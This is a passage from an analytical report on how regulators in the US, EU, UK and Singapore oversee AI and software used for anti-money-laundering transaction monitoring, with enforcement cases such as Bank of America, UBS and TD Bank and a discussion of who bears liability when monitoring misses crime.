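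Regulators could probably still bring the largest cases under the new standard, because a bank that left whole categories of payments unmonitored for years would struggle to argue that the failure was insignificant. The greater risk is that supervisors would lose some of their power to demand repairs early, while a fault is still small or its size is unknown. When a payment business grows quickly, as Community Federal's did, a faulty filter that affects a few customers one year can affect thousands the next.

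Supporters also have yet to show that a bank that spends less on low-risk customers will move the money to high-risk ones rather than keep the savings. FinCEN asked commenters how firms could assess changes in the total resources they devote to compliance, which suggests it has no settled way to tell whether a bank has moved the money or kept it.

### Evidence that a model works

Large banks have long kept records to show that their models work, as part of a practice called model risk management. It is meant to stop a bank from making bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. For a transaction monitoring model, the work has four main parts.

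The bank documents what the model is for, what data it uses, what it can't detect, and why the bank chose its threshold. Someone who didn't build the model then validates it by checking its design and testing it on cases it hasn't seen. After launch, the bank monitors results, for example by testing cases below the threshold. It also applies these controls to software it buys.

Software bought from a vendor is the hardest to check, because the vendor may keep its training data and inner workings secret. The bank can still run known cases through the software, compare the results with another method and require the vendor to give notice of changes. Notice is especially important for language models, because a vendor's update can change the model's answers after the bank has tested it. In 2023, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC issued joint guidance stating that hiring a vendor doesn't reduce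 a bank's responsibility for complying with the law.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC replaced the 2011 model risk guidance. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on how that guidance applied to AML systems, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026) describes the new version as more flexible.

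Its coverage of the tools in this field is uneven:

| Tool | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that scores transactions | The guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but the statement specific to AML systems is gone |
| Language model that drafts suspicious activity reports | Outside the guidance |
| AI agent that investigates alerts | Outside the guidance |

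The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) confirms that other AI models remain covered. Withdrawing the 2021 statement doesn't by itself exempt conventional AML models from the general guidance, but it leaves banks without a text explaining how the guidance applies to those models.

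FinCEN may want lighter treatment for AML models. A week before the new guidance came out, it wrote in the Federal Register that it shared some of the industry's concerns that the old approach was too burdensome and poorly suited to illicit finance. Firms had raised those concerns in comments on a 2021 request for information. FinCEN had never been a party to the guidance, but said it would work with the bank regulators on the problem.

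Even where the guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, according to OCC (2026). The accounting firm KPMG explains that criticism can still follow when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. An examiner would therefore have to connect a missing validation report to a real weakness in the bank's program.

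Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Community Federal is far smaller, but its automated triage contributed to a consent order. Asset size is a poor guide to this kind of risk because a small sponsor bank can process payments for very large fintech companies.

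An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask the public for information about generative and agentic models. They had a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed rules for AI agents could quickly become obsolete. But banks are already using agents to investigate alerts, without guidance specific to these tools on how many closed alerts to recheck or what an agent's log should contain.

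Despite the exclusion, a bank that uses an AI agent is still legally required to have its program tested independently and to report activity it has reason to suspect. An examiner can therefore ask for evidence that the agent works, although the bank and the examiner may disagree about how much is enough.

### What an examiner can learn from the records

Records can show whether a bank tested its system, what it found and how long the bank took to respond. This is often the most useful information for an examiner, because understanding it doesn't require expertise in AI. In Merrill's case, the important facts were the test results and the years that passed before anyone changed the threshold.

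It is much harder to learn from a few files how often the software is wrong. Suppose a system closed 100,000 alerts last year and 1% of those closures were mistakes. An examiner who reviewed 50 closures at random would have about a 61% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of finding no mistakes. With 300 closures, the chance would fall to about 5%.

Even one mistake among the 50 would be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%, or from about 50 wrong closures to more than 10,000. The examiner couldn't tell from this sample whether the fault was isolated or systemic, and the power to act might depend on that distinction under the 2026 proposals. To find out, the examiner would need a larger sample or an explanation of why the software made the mistake. If the fault was in a written rule, the examiner might be able to count every alert it affected,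 but a language model's mistake may not be traceable to any such rule.

Even complete records have other gaps. They contain no alert for a launderer the system never flagged. A validation report describes the version of the system the bank tested, which may not be the one now in use. An AI agent's written reasons may not accurately describe what drove its decision.

Examiners can also inspect only the records a bank has kept. Banks don't have to document decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, and FinCEN has asked whether it should drop the requirement that compliance programs be in writing. A bank that automated its investigations and kept only the final decisions would save on storage and paperwork. But an examiner who later found a missed crime could not tell whether the AI agent had overlooked the evidence, never searched for it, or found and dismissed it.

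## What regulators in the EU, the UK and Singapore still control

Firms in the EU, the UK and Singapore still do the work of detecting financial crime. From July 10, 2027, an EU bank that hires another company to monitor its transactions must be able to show its supervisor that it understands how and why the company does the work. The UK relies more on named managers, whom regulators can fine personally if they neglect the controls they are responsible for. Singapore has issued guidelines for every kind of AI, including the AI agents that US regulators left out of their own guidance.

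### The EU's single rulebook

The EU has mostly set anti-money-laundering rules through directives, which each member state turns into its own law, so a bank in six countries could face six versions of the same duty. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* will apply directly in every member state from July 10, 2027. Football clubs and agents have until July 10, 2029, according to Arendt's *Regulation on the prevention of the use of the financial system*.

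The new rules on vendors go further than the American principle that a bank stays responsible for work it hands over. Under the European Union's *Article 18 Outsourcing* (2024), a firm must notify its supervisor before the provider starts work and check regularly that the provider follows the firm's own procedures. It remains fully liable for anything the provider does or fails to do. With narrow exceptions, the firm can't outsource these tasks at all:

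- proposing and approving the assessment of risks across its business;
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- deciding a customer's risk profile;
- deciding to take on a customer or carry out a one-off transaction;
- reporting suspicions to the financial intelligence unit;
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity.

The last item matters most for AI. If a vendor that runs a bank's monitoring model wants to raise the alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 because analysts can't keep up, it can recommend the change, but the bank has to approve it. A manager can read a fixed rule before approving it, but a model made of hundreds of small decision trees has no readable list of criteria. It probably makes most sense for the bank to approve the model's inputs, threshold and test results, including tests of activity it didn't flag. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering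 Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on outsourcing by July 10, 2027, the day the rulebook takes effect, so banks may have to sign contracts before they know what AMLA expects.

Article 18 limits what a bank can outsource to another company, and Article 76 of the same regulation covers decisions the bank leaves to its own software. Article 76 allows automated decisions, including those made with AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank takes on, refuses or drops a customer, or changes how closely it checks one.

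That list doesn't include closing an alert, so a bank's software could apparently still close alerts without anyone reading them, as Community Federal's did. The bank would remain liable for inadequate monitoring. An employee would have to be involved in tightening the checks on the furniture importer, but not necessarily in dismissing the alert that should have led to that change.

### AMLA and its 40 firms

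The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created AMLA to supervise high-risk firms, bring national supervisors' methods closer together and help financial intelligence units cooperate. From 2028 it will directly supervise 40 of the most complex high-risk institutions or groups (AMLA, December 2025).

To be eligible for direct supervision by AMLA, a firm must have 20,000 customers or €50 million in transactions in six EU countries (Boffa, *How Europe's 40 directly supervised will be decided*). National supervisors had until August 15, 2026 to collect the data used to identify eligible firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *AMLA issues reporting package for the identification of provisionally eligible obliged entities*, 2026). An AMLA executive said in June that shortlisting had already started (*AMLA 'Already' Shortlisting Institutions for Direct Supervision*, 2026), but the formal selection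 runs for six months from July 1, 2027.

AMLA will review the list every three years. Mondaq's *Direct supervisory powers of the new European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* explains that AMLA can also take over supervision of a firm outside the list if the firm seems to be failing systematically and poses a significant risk.

Joint teams of AMLA and national staff will be able to inspect the firms chosen for direct supervision on site and demand documents from them, which gives AMLA access to the monitoring models of some of Europe's largest banks. AMLA can also order these firms to fix problems and can fine them. National supervisors will remain responsible for all other firms, including any sponsor bank that operates in only one country.

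AMLA uses its own models to assess firms' risks, and AMLA (2026) wrote in May that the data collection to test and calibrate them was nearly finished. These models rank firms rather than search for criminal payments. They also depend on good evidence about each firm's controls, because a bank whose software misses most suspicious activity will report little of it and could look safer than it is.

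### How the AI Act treats AML systems

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Their developers must document how the systems work, test their accuracy, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses.

Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, includes AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The exception doesn't mention money laundering, but transaction monitoring is probably not on the list anyway, because it doesn't evaluate creditworthiness and no other entry clearly covers it. The act's preamble states that financial intelligence units' analysis of anti-money-laundering information should not count as high-risk law enforcement. The list also excludes software that only confirms that an applicant is the person in the passport.

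A bank therefore can't exempt a system just by calling it fraud detection. If the bank uses the same score to spot stolen identities and to decide who gets a loan, the loan decision would probably bring the score under the high-risk rules.

It is a little odd that a model that helps a bank refuse someone a loan is high-risk but one that helps it close the same person's account is not, since losing the account may do more harm. The best argument for the distinction is that AML law already regulates the models used to close accounts. But AML supervisors have mainly looked for missed crime, so they may pay less attention to people a system wrongly flags.

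The EU AI Act bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Transaction monitoring normally starts from what a customer has done with their money, so it falls well outside the ban. A model that flagged people only for their nationality and age would be much harder to defend.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on July 27, 2026, and delayed the act's duties for uses such as credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, which is 16 months later than first planned.

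The delay does not directly affect most AML systems, because the postponed duties would not have applied to them. But the AML rulebook will now take effect nearly five months before the high-risk rules, so banks that planned to use one set of controls for credit and AML models will have to meet the AML deadline first.

### Britain's test of outcomes

British AML law comes mainly from Parliament and the Treasury, and the FCA supervises banks' compliance with it. The Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 require a firm to assess the laundering risks of new technology before and during its adoption. A firm can hire someone else to carry out customer checks, but it stays liable for any failure.

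The FCA has chosen to apply existing duties to AI rather than write separate rules, and says it cares more about outcomes than the method a firm uses. This is practical because the same standard covers a fixed rule, a machine-learning model and an agent, and doesn't become obsolete when a vendor releases something new.

Nobody can observe how much crime a system missed, so the FCA often has to judge a firm's process rather than its results, as it did at Monzo and Starling.

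The FCA can examine a system by sending its own staff or by making the bank hire an independent reviewer, as it did at Monzo. A second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has set principles for model risk management that took effect in May 2024. They cover all of a bank's models, including AI, but only at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. That leaves out many smaller banks, as the $30 billion guideline does in the United States.

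The FCA also helps firms test AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives them computing power and data for early experiments. In AI Live Testing, firms work with the FCA as they start using a system with real customers. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Santander and Monzo. FCA staff can use these schemes to learn how models behave outside a vendor's demonstration. But the schemes are voluntary, and a firm whose software closes too many alerts has little reason to apply.

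The FCA is due to supervise many more firms. In October 2025 the UK government chose it to take over AML supervision of lawyers, accountants and company formation agents, which was then split between 22 professional bodies and the tax authority. The change, which needed legislation, would let one supervisor examine both the agent who set up a shell company and the bank that opened its account. That could help with the ownership problems that banks struggle to solve alone.

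It would also bring the FCA roughly 60,000 firms, many too small to have a monitoring model. Checking whether a two-person law firm asked a client sensible questions requires a different kind of examiner from checking a bank's software, and the FCA would need enough of both.

### The manager who has to answer

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must make named people responsible for particular areas, including its controls against financial crime. It also has a money laundering reporting officer, whose appointment the FCA approves.

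The FCA can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take. A manager isn't liable just because the software missed a launderer. One who ordered below-threshold tests, read the results and acted on them would have a good defence, but one who only accepted the vendor's accuracy figures would have a poor one.

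In a 2023 case outside AML, the PRA fined TSB bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise an outside supplier properly before a disastrous move to a new computer system. Regulators could make a similar argument against a manager who bought a triage agent without checking the vendor's work.

The regime seems well suited to a failure like Merrill's, because a British regulator could have asked one person to explain why the threshold stayed the same for so long. But its threat to individuals depends on regulators' willingness to use it, and in the Monzo and Starling notices the FCA fined the banks themselves. The regime also doesn't cover payment and electronic money firms, which do a good deal of the automated monitoring.

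It is still unclear what counts as a reasonable step when nobody at the bank fully understands the model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI. Without that guidance, a cautious manager may avoid a better system because the old one is easier to explain.

Even when a firm uses AI tools, its reporting officer must consider any suspicion an employee reports internally and decide whether the firm has to tell the authorities. As in the EU, though, this human step comes late, so the officer never hears about an alert that software closes before anyone forms a suspicion.

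### Singapore's guidelines for all AI

MAS, Singapore's financial supervisor, writes the AML rules for banks and examines them, so the same agency sets the standard and interprets it. On October 7, 2026, it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover generative AI and AI agents.

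MAS expects firms to assign clear accountability for AI risks, maintain controls throughout a system's life and manage risks from outside suppliers, with more effort where the risk is greater (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Firms remain accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

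Firms can adopt the guidelines in two phases. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 7, 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply a year later. The later phase includes testing and monitoring, the expectations most likely to expose a faulty triage system. The guidelines are supervisory expectations, not law, but Singapore's AML rules for banks are already binding, and a bank can't use the phase-in period as an excuse for missing suspicious transactions.

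### What MAS found at the banks

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how selected banks manage AI and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS wanted to collect good practices for other firms to copy, so the paper is weak evidence of how often banks fall short. It also doesn't measure how much money laundering the banks' models caught.

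It is more useful on how banks decide which models to check. Most rated each model on its possible impact, its complexity and how much the bank relied on it, including how far people could intervene. One bank had an independent team validate all its AI. Most of the others did this only for higher-risk models and let the developers' colleagues, sometimes in the same reporting line, review the rest. The rating can therefore determine whether an independent team validates a model.

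A bank could underrate the risk of software that only ranks alerts, because staff still make the decisions. ACIP's *Industry Perspectives on Best Practices*, a paper from Singapore's partnership of banks and authorities, describes banks already using machine learning for this ranking. If staff have time for only the top 1,000 of 10,000 alerts, the model's ranking in practice determines that the other 9,000 go unread, so the risk rating should depend on what happens to those alerts.

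Some banks made developers build a simpler "challenger" model and show that the complex one did better. This requirement adds little work, and it is sensible because a more complex system isn't always better at everything. Torres and colleagues found this when they compared their system with a simple rule.

MAS has also inspected transaction monitoring more directly at a group of banks, and it turned its recommendations to them into guidance for the whole industry. WongPartnership's *Guidance for Effective AML/CFT Transaction Monitoring Controls* summarises that guidance. In July 2025, MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million over a S$3 billion money laundering case. Most of them had not properly reviewed transactions that their own systems had flagged, a failure that better detection software would have done little to fix.

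### Supervisors with their own software

Governments also use software to look for suspicious activity themselves. They are getting better at work they have done for decades, rather than taking detection back from firms. FinCEN began using an AI system in 1993, three years before the SAR existed. The system could search only the cash reports that firms had sent. It linked those that shared a name, an account or an address and scored them for signs of laundering. In about two years it processed some 20 million reports and produced around 400 leads, involving about $1 billion.

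In a recent case in Singapore, the supervisor noticed a potential problem first. MAS's *Strengthening AML/CFT Controls and Practices to Detect and Mitigate Risks of Misuse* (2023) describes inspections that began because MAS's own surveillance identified several firms handling potentially concerning flows of money through companies and complex structures. A supervisor can compare many firms and see that one handles an unusual share of such payments, which the firm might not notice from its own records. MAS used the surveillance to decide where to send inspectors, but it didn't establish that the money was criminal.

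MAS is now testing whether it can help find risky accounts before victims lose money. In a trial that Mondo Visione describes, it has combined data from five banks to build scam-detection models, and supplied a secure environment for the work. COSMIC lets a bank share details once a customer has shown several warning signs, whereas a model trained on pooled data could find those signs in the first place. The Hertha and Aurora simulations predicted this kind of gain, but a trial with real transactions should give a better idea of its size. Banks still have to monitor their own customers.

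Britain's National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, began a similar project with seven banks in 2024. The banks supplied data on accounts that showed signs of crime, and the agency combined it with its own intelligence. It reported early on that the work had revealed eight suspected criminal networks. Those are promising leads, and unlike a bank, the agency could pursue them itself. The count doesn't show how many of them led to convictions, or how many innocent customers the search also picked out.

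The FCA has also used software to test the banks' own tools. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it gave firms invented customer and payment data containing sanctioned names and variants of them, then checked which names their screening caught. By September 2023 it had assessed the sanctions controls of more than 90 firms. It found that some systems were badly calibrated and some firms didn't understand the tools they had bought.

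Putting known cases into a system and checking how it responds avoids much of the problem with records, because the examiner doesn't need to read a validation report or trust an agent's explanation. This is harder for transaction monitoring, where the examiner has to invent a launderer's transactions and the bank may learn to catch the invented ones. But a supervisor could change the cases each time and run the same set at several banks, which would let it compare their systems directly for the first time.

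Most of these tools improve supervision or help combine information firms already hold. None of the projects has shown how much crime it found beyond what banks' own monitoring would have caught, so there is little evidence yet that the state could take over much of the detection.

### The same triage agent in each system

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent that closes alerts, and after a year its supervisor suspects that the agent closes too many. The supervisor would start from different rules in the EU, the UK and Singapore.

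| | EU, from July 2027 | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | EU lawmakers, with details from AMLA | Parliament, the Treasury and the FCA | MAS |
| **Who inspects the agent** | The national supervisor, or AMLA at 40 firms from 2028 | The FCA, or a reviewer it makes the bank hire | MAS |
| **What the bank can't hand over** | Six listed tasks, including approval of the detection criteria | The reporting officer's decision on internal reports, and liability for the checks | Accountability for the agent, even if a vendor runs it |

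An EU supervisor could ask who at the bank approved the agent's criteria and whether that person understood them. The FCA could ask which senior manager was responsible and what that manager did when the first bad results came in. MAS could ask how the bank rated the agent's risk and who tested it. In the United States, the bank would be just as responsible for the vendor's work. But it would have no list of tasks it must keep in-house, and the 2026 model risk guidance would not cover the agent.

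The British approach looks strongest against the failures that regulators have documented so far, because people at Merrill and Starling had warnings and didn't act on them. The EU's rules should help more where a bank has never understood its vendor's system, and only Singapore's were written expressly with AI agents in mind. But none of the three sets a minimum number of closed alerts that a bank must recheck, so a supervisor may still have to find out for itself how often a bank's AI agent is wrong.

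## Who answers when the system misses crime

When a monitoring system misses a crime, the state holds the licensed firm responsible. The managers who ran the program, the fintech that brought in the customer and the company that wrote the software sometimes pay too, mostly under contracts and occasionally through penalties. Victims often get nothing from any of them. In Britain, however, payment firms must repay victims of certain frauds even if their systems worked as well as anyone could expect.

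### Bank of America

In October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, the OCC imposed one of $750 million, and OFAC settled with the bank for $11.6 million. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains that FinCEN counts the OCC's penalty toward its own. The bank therefore owes about $1.21 billion in all.

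The bank missed the deadline for reporting suspicious transactions worth over $5 billion, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of that involved threats the government treats as priorities, such as Chinese money laundering networks. FinCEN dates the conduct from January 2018 to July 2025.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), issued almost two years before the penalty, gives the clearest account of what was wrong with the bank's software. The OCC found that the bank had systemically failed to set appropriate thresholds for investigating alerts and hadn't put enough resources into investigations. The first finding matches what the SEC later described at Merrill Lynch, which used the bank's scoring system.

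By October 2026 the OCC had concluded that the system failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) adds that the bank knew for years that it wasn't passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators. Most of those trillions were presumably innocent payments. The bank eventually recognised $5 billion as suspicious, and that figure may grow because FinCEN has ordered a review of past transactions.

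The bank still found some of its suspicious customers, but Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports the Treasury's finding that it relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and warnings from other institutions. FinCEN had justified the reporting system in 1995 on the ground that banks notice things officials can't, but in this case officials were alerting the bank.

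More than a year after the 2024 order, the bank had completed few of the significant steps it needed to take and was still failing to escalate suspicious activity. A gap in its monitoring also let through potential trade-based laundering, in which criminals move value by misdescribing goods or their price.

The 475 apparent sanctions violations had more varied causes. Technical and human errors sent payments through blocked banks, poorly calibrated alerts let people on sanctions lists withdraw money, and staff were slow to update watchlists. OFAC judged the violations non-egregious but did not reduce the base penalty.

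Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the case as a warning to firms that lack empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. Neither regulator blamed AI. The point about oversight is better supported than the headline's claim of overreliance, because a bank that leaves a threshold unchanged for years after its own tests have gone badly is ignoring its technology more than relying on it.

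Bank of America told CNBC that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs. Its spokesperson said "we are responsible for getting it right", and the law does hold the bank responsible.

### What "willful" means

Bank of America admitted that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, but only in the civil sense of "willfully." To prove willfulness in a civil case, FinCEN has to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness. It doesn't have to show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive.

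Suppose a bank's tests show that a quarter of the alerts it ignores about one type of customer should have led to reports. A manager who overlooks the results may only have been careless. If she reads them and leaves the threshold unchanged for three years, FinCEN has a good case for reckless disregard. If she cancels the next test to avoid having another bad result on file, that looks like willful blindness. The standard therefore removes part of the apparent advantage of not testing.

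Penalties can be much larger for willful violations than for negligent ones. For negligence, the statute allows $500 per violation and up to $50,000 more for a pattern, before adjustments for inflation. Nearly all of a penalty like Bank of America's depends on the violations being willful.

Criminal cases are harder to prove because prosecutors generally have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Justice Department has said it will concentrate on willful compliance violations "that facilitate significant criminal activity", according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. A bank that ran a poor compliance program but can't be tied to a serious crime is therefore more likely to face a civil penalty than a prosecution.

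### What went wrong at the other firms

UBS's American brokerage promised FinCEN in 2018 that it would fix its monitoring of foreign-currency transfers. It made no changes until 2021, and the new system didn't work properly until 2023. According to Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, the brokerage's leaders knew about the delay and didn't tell FinCEN.

In the meantime, staff used a spreadsheet full of coding errors to select some of the transactions for review. Investigators missed customers with obvious warning signs, including a beneficial owner who was under investigation for money laundering. Troutman Pepper Locke counts more than 50,000 unmonitored transfers. FinCEN, quoted by Miller Chevalier, says UBS failed to "appropriately monitor" more than 61,500 transfers, worth over $10.5 billion. FinCEN's description is safer because UBS did monitor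 some transfers, but did it badly.

FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS in August 2026, a record for a broker. The previous record, set five months earlier, was the $80 million penalty against Canaccord Genuity described in Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). FinCEN credited $48 million that UBS owed to three other regulators, and will waive up to $15 million more for what UBS spends on a look-back and an outside review. UBS will pay the Treasury between $62 million and $77 million, depending partly on that spending.

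TD Bank's failure was larger and more deliberate. The bank chose to exclude whole categories of transactions from its automated monitoring, including all domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries payments such as wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about 92% of its transaction volume, worth roughly $18 trillion, was not monitored this way. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In its 2024 order, which CapEdge reproduces, the OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in TD's monitoring. TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges that October and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion in total.

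American Express is harder to classify. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026) reports that the OCC penalised American Express's national bank $350 million in October 2026 for a deficient program, late suspicious activity reports, and violations of the rules on customer due diligence and identification. These violations don't show whether the cause was software, staffing or neglect. But the identification violations place part of the failure at the first step, identifying customers, where better transaction monitoring wouldn't help.

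The other three cases can be sorted by cause:

| Cause | Bank of America | UBS | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data or coverage | Gap in monitoring for trade-based laundering | Foreign-currency transfers missed or poorly checked | Most of its transaction volume, by choice |
| Thresholds known to be bad | Yes, for years | Not a main finding | Not the main problem, since most payments never reached a threshold |
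| Too few staff, or staff without the skills | Both | Too few, according to the 2018 order | Tight limits on compliance spending |
| Ignored warnings | Own knowledge, then the OCC's 2024 order | FinCEN's 2018 order | Auditors, consultants and regulators |

Ignored warnings appear in every column, and every firm could have acted on them without a better algorithm. But regulators find it easiest to prove willfulness when a firm has left memos and test results, and a bank whose model misses launderers is much less likely to face a consent order if it has no records of the problem. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often ignored warnings are the reason crime is missed.

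Penalty totals also depend on a few large cases and on the government's priorities. Paul Weiss puts US penalties and seizures for money laundering and sanctions violations at about $940 million in 2025, down from $3.55 billion in 2024, when TD settled. Bank of America alone exceeded the 2025 total. A firm can't infer much about the quality of its monitoring from a year when penalties are low.

### Fintech partners and software vendors

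The duty stays with the licensed firm because the licence gives the state power over it. If a bank could transfer its liability along with the work, it could hire a company with no assets, leaving the regulator with no one it could effectively penalise. The bank also makes decisions that a vendor doesn't, such as which customers to accept and how many investigators to employ.

A fintech company with its own licence, such as a money transmitter, owes the state the same kind of duty as a bank. Block, which runs Cash App, agreed in January 2025 to pay state regulators $80 million over its anti-money-laundering program, and paid New York another $40 million that April. A fintech that only markets accounts for a sponsor bank usually owes the bank whatever their contract requires, such as passing on customer data and reporting odd behaviour.

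US bank supervisors can examine unlicensed companies that perform services for banks, and they can penalise an outside contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in a violation likely to do the bank significant harm. But they mostly act against the bank instead, as at Community Federal. In 2022, the OCC required Blue Ridge Bank, in Virginia, to get the OCC's approval before taking on new fintech partners. An order like that also hurts fintechs that did nothing wrong, since they can't launch with that bank without approval.

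Contracts determine who bears the cost afterwards. Suppose a sponsor bank pays a vendor $2 million a year for triage software, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. A fintech partner has promised to cover losses its customers cause, but has only $5 million. The vendor changes the software without warning, the software closes genuine alerts about the fintech's customers, and the bank pays a $30 million penalty and $10 million for a look-back. Even if the vendor pays up to its limit and the fintech bankrupts itself by paying all it has, the bank recovers only $7 million and bears the other $33 million.

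The bank may not recover even that much. The vendor will argue that the bank chose the threshold, supplied poor data or failed to test the update. A court might also refuse to let a bank pass on a penalty for its own willful violation.

This gives the vendor more reason to reduce false alarms than to catch crime. Customers notice when false alarms fall, which helps the vendor sell software, but the vendor bears few of the consequences of missed crime. A bank can partly correct this incentive by requiring notice of every change, the right to run its own test cases, and a higher liability limit for changes the vendor didn't disclose. It could also tie part of the fee to the results of below-threshold tests, so that the vendor is paid for finding crime as well as for saving work.

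Regulators have punished outside advisers for their own misconduct rather than for crimes their products missed. In 2014 PricewaterhouseCoopers paid New York $25 million and accepted a two-year ban on some consulting work, after the state's regulator found that it had watered down a report on a Japanese bank's sanctions compliance. A vendor might face similar penalties for hiding known faults from a bank's examiners, but probably not for honestly selling a mediocre model.

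### Directors and compliance officers

The board oversees the program and makes sure that the compliance officer has the authority and staff to run it. For example, a supervisor's 2024 order against Bank of America required the board to appoint a committee, with a majority of outside directors, to meet at least quarterly and track the repairs. The order also required that the board receive a report of every case in which bad data, models or thresholds kept suspicious activity from being reviewed, along with the tests confirming that the fix worked.

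The order also requires Bank of America to document the key facts behind each decision not to file a suspicious activity report, which the October 2025 guidance says ordinary banks needn't do. It refers the bank to the two documents on model risk that regulators withdrew in April 2026, but the order's own requirement for independent validation doesn't depend on them.

Directors also owe duties to the company, and the leading American case on those duties involves money laundering. After AmSouth Bank was fined in 2004 for failing to report suspicions, shareholders sued its directors personally. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors are liable for poor oversight only if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system or consciously failed to monitor the one they had. AmSouth's board had a system and received reports from it, so the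 bank's failures alone did not make the directors liable.

Bank of America's parent is also a Delaware company. Law360's *BofA Sued After $1.2B Fine For AML Compliance Gaps* reports two class actions against the bank since the fine. The bank's admissions should make it easier to prove that its monitoring failed. Anyone seeking to hold its directors personally liable would still have to show what the directors knew and when.

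FinCEN can penalise individuals as well as firms, but it rarely penalises individuals. Its best-known case was against Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, who could have cut off agents implicated in fraud but didn't. FinCEN sought $1 million in 2014, and Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 over the bank's alert caps. Two senior compliance officers had warned him about the program.

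Both had authority and knew about the problem, so penalising them is fairer than penalising an analyst who misjudged an alert or an officer whose board had refused requests for staff. Penalising people without that authority would mainly discourage good candidates from taking the job. Federal banking rules generally stop a bank from paying such a penalty on an executive's behalf, so even a modest one can hurt the executive financially.

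In October 2026, the month of the Bank of America and American Express penalties, the OCC also sanctioned two individuals, a vault teller and a former operations processor, both of whom had embezzled money at other banks. That contrasts with $1.1 billion in corporate penalties, though cases against executives often come later. Haider's came two years after MoneyGram's settlement, and LaFontaine's came two years after U.S. Bank's. Britain's senior-manager regime at least identifies in advance who would have to explain a failure.

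### A crime the model could not have caught

All these firms had warnings. The harder case is a bank that did everything properly and still missed the crime.

Suppose a bank validates its model in January, samples activity below the alert threshold every quarter and fixes any problems it finds. At the start of March, a gang begins paying 200 retired customers to receive $1,500 a month each and pass it on in payments that look like rent. The amounts and payees resemble those of thousands of honest pensioners. The model raises no alert, and none of the accounts appears in the quarterly samples. By the time police arrest the organisers in November, $2.4 million has passed through the accounts.

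The bank has probably not broken the reporting rule, because it had no facts that gave it reason to suspect anyone. A reasonably designed program can miss a well-disguised scheme, and a bank that tests its program carefully is not showing reckless disregard. So nobody answers to the state for the missed $2.4 million. But once the police contact the bank, it has facts to examine and a deadline for reporting what it finds. If one of the organisers was on a sanctions list, the bank would also be strictly liable for dealing with him.

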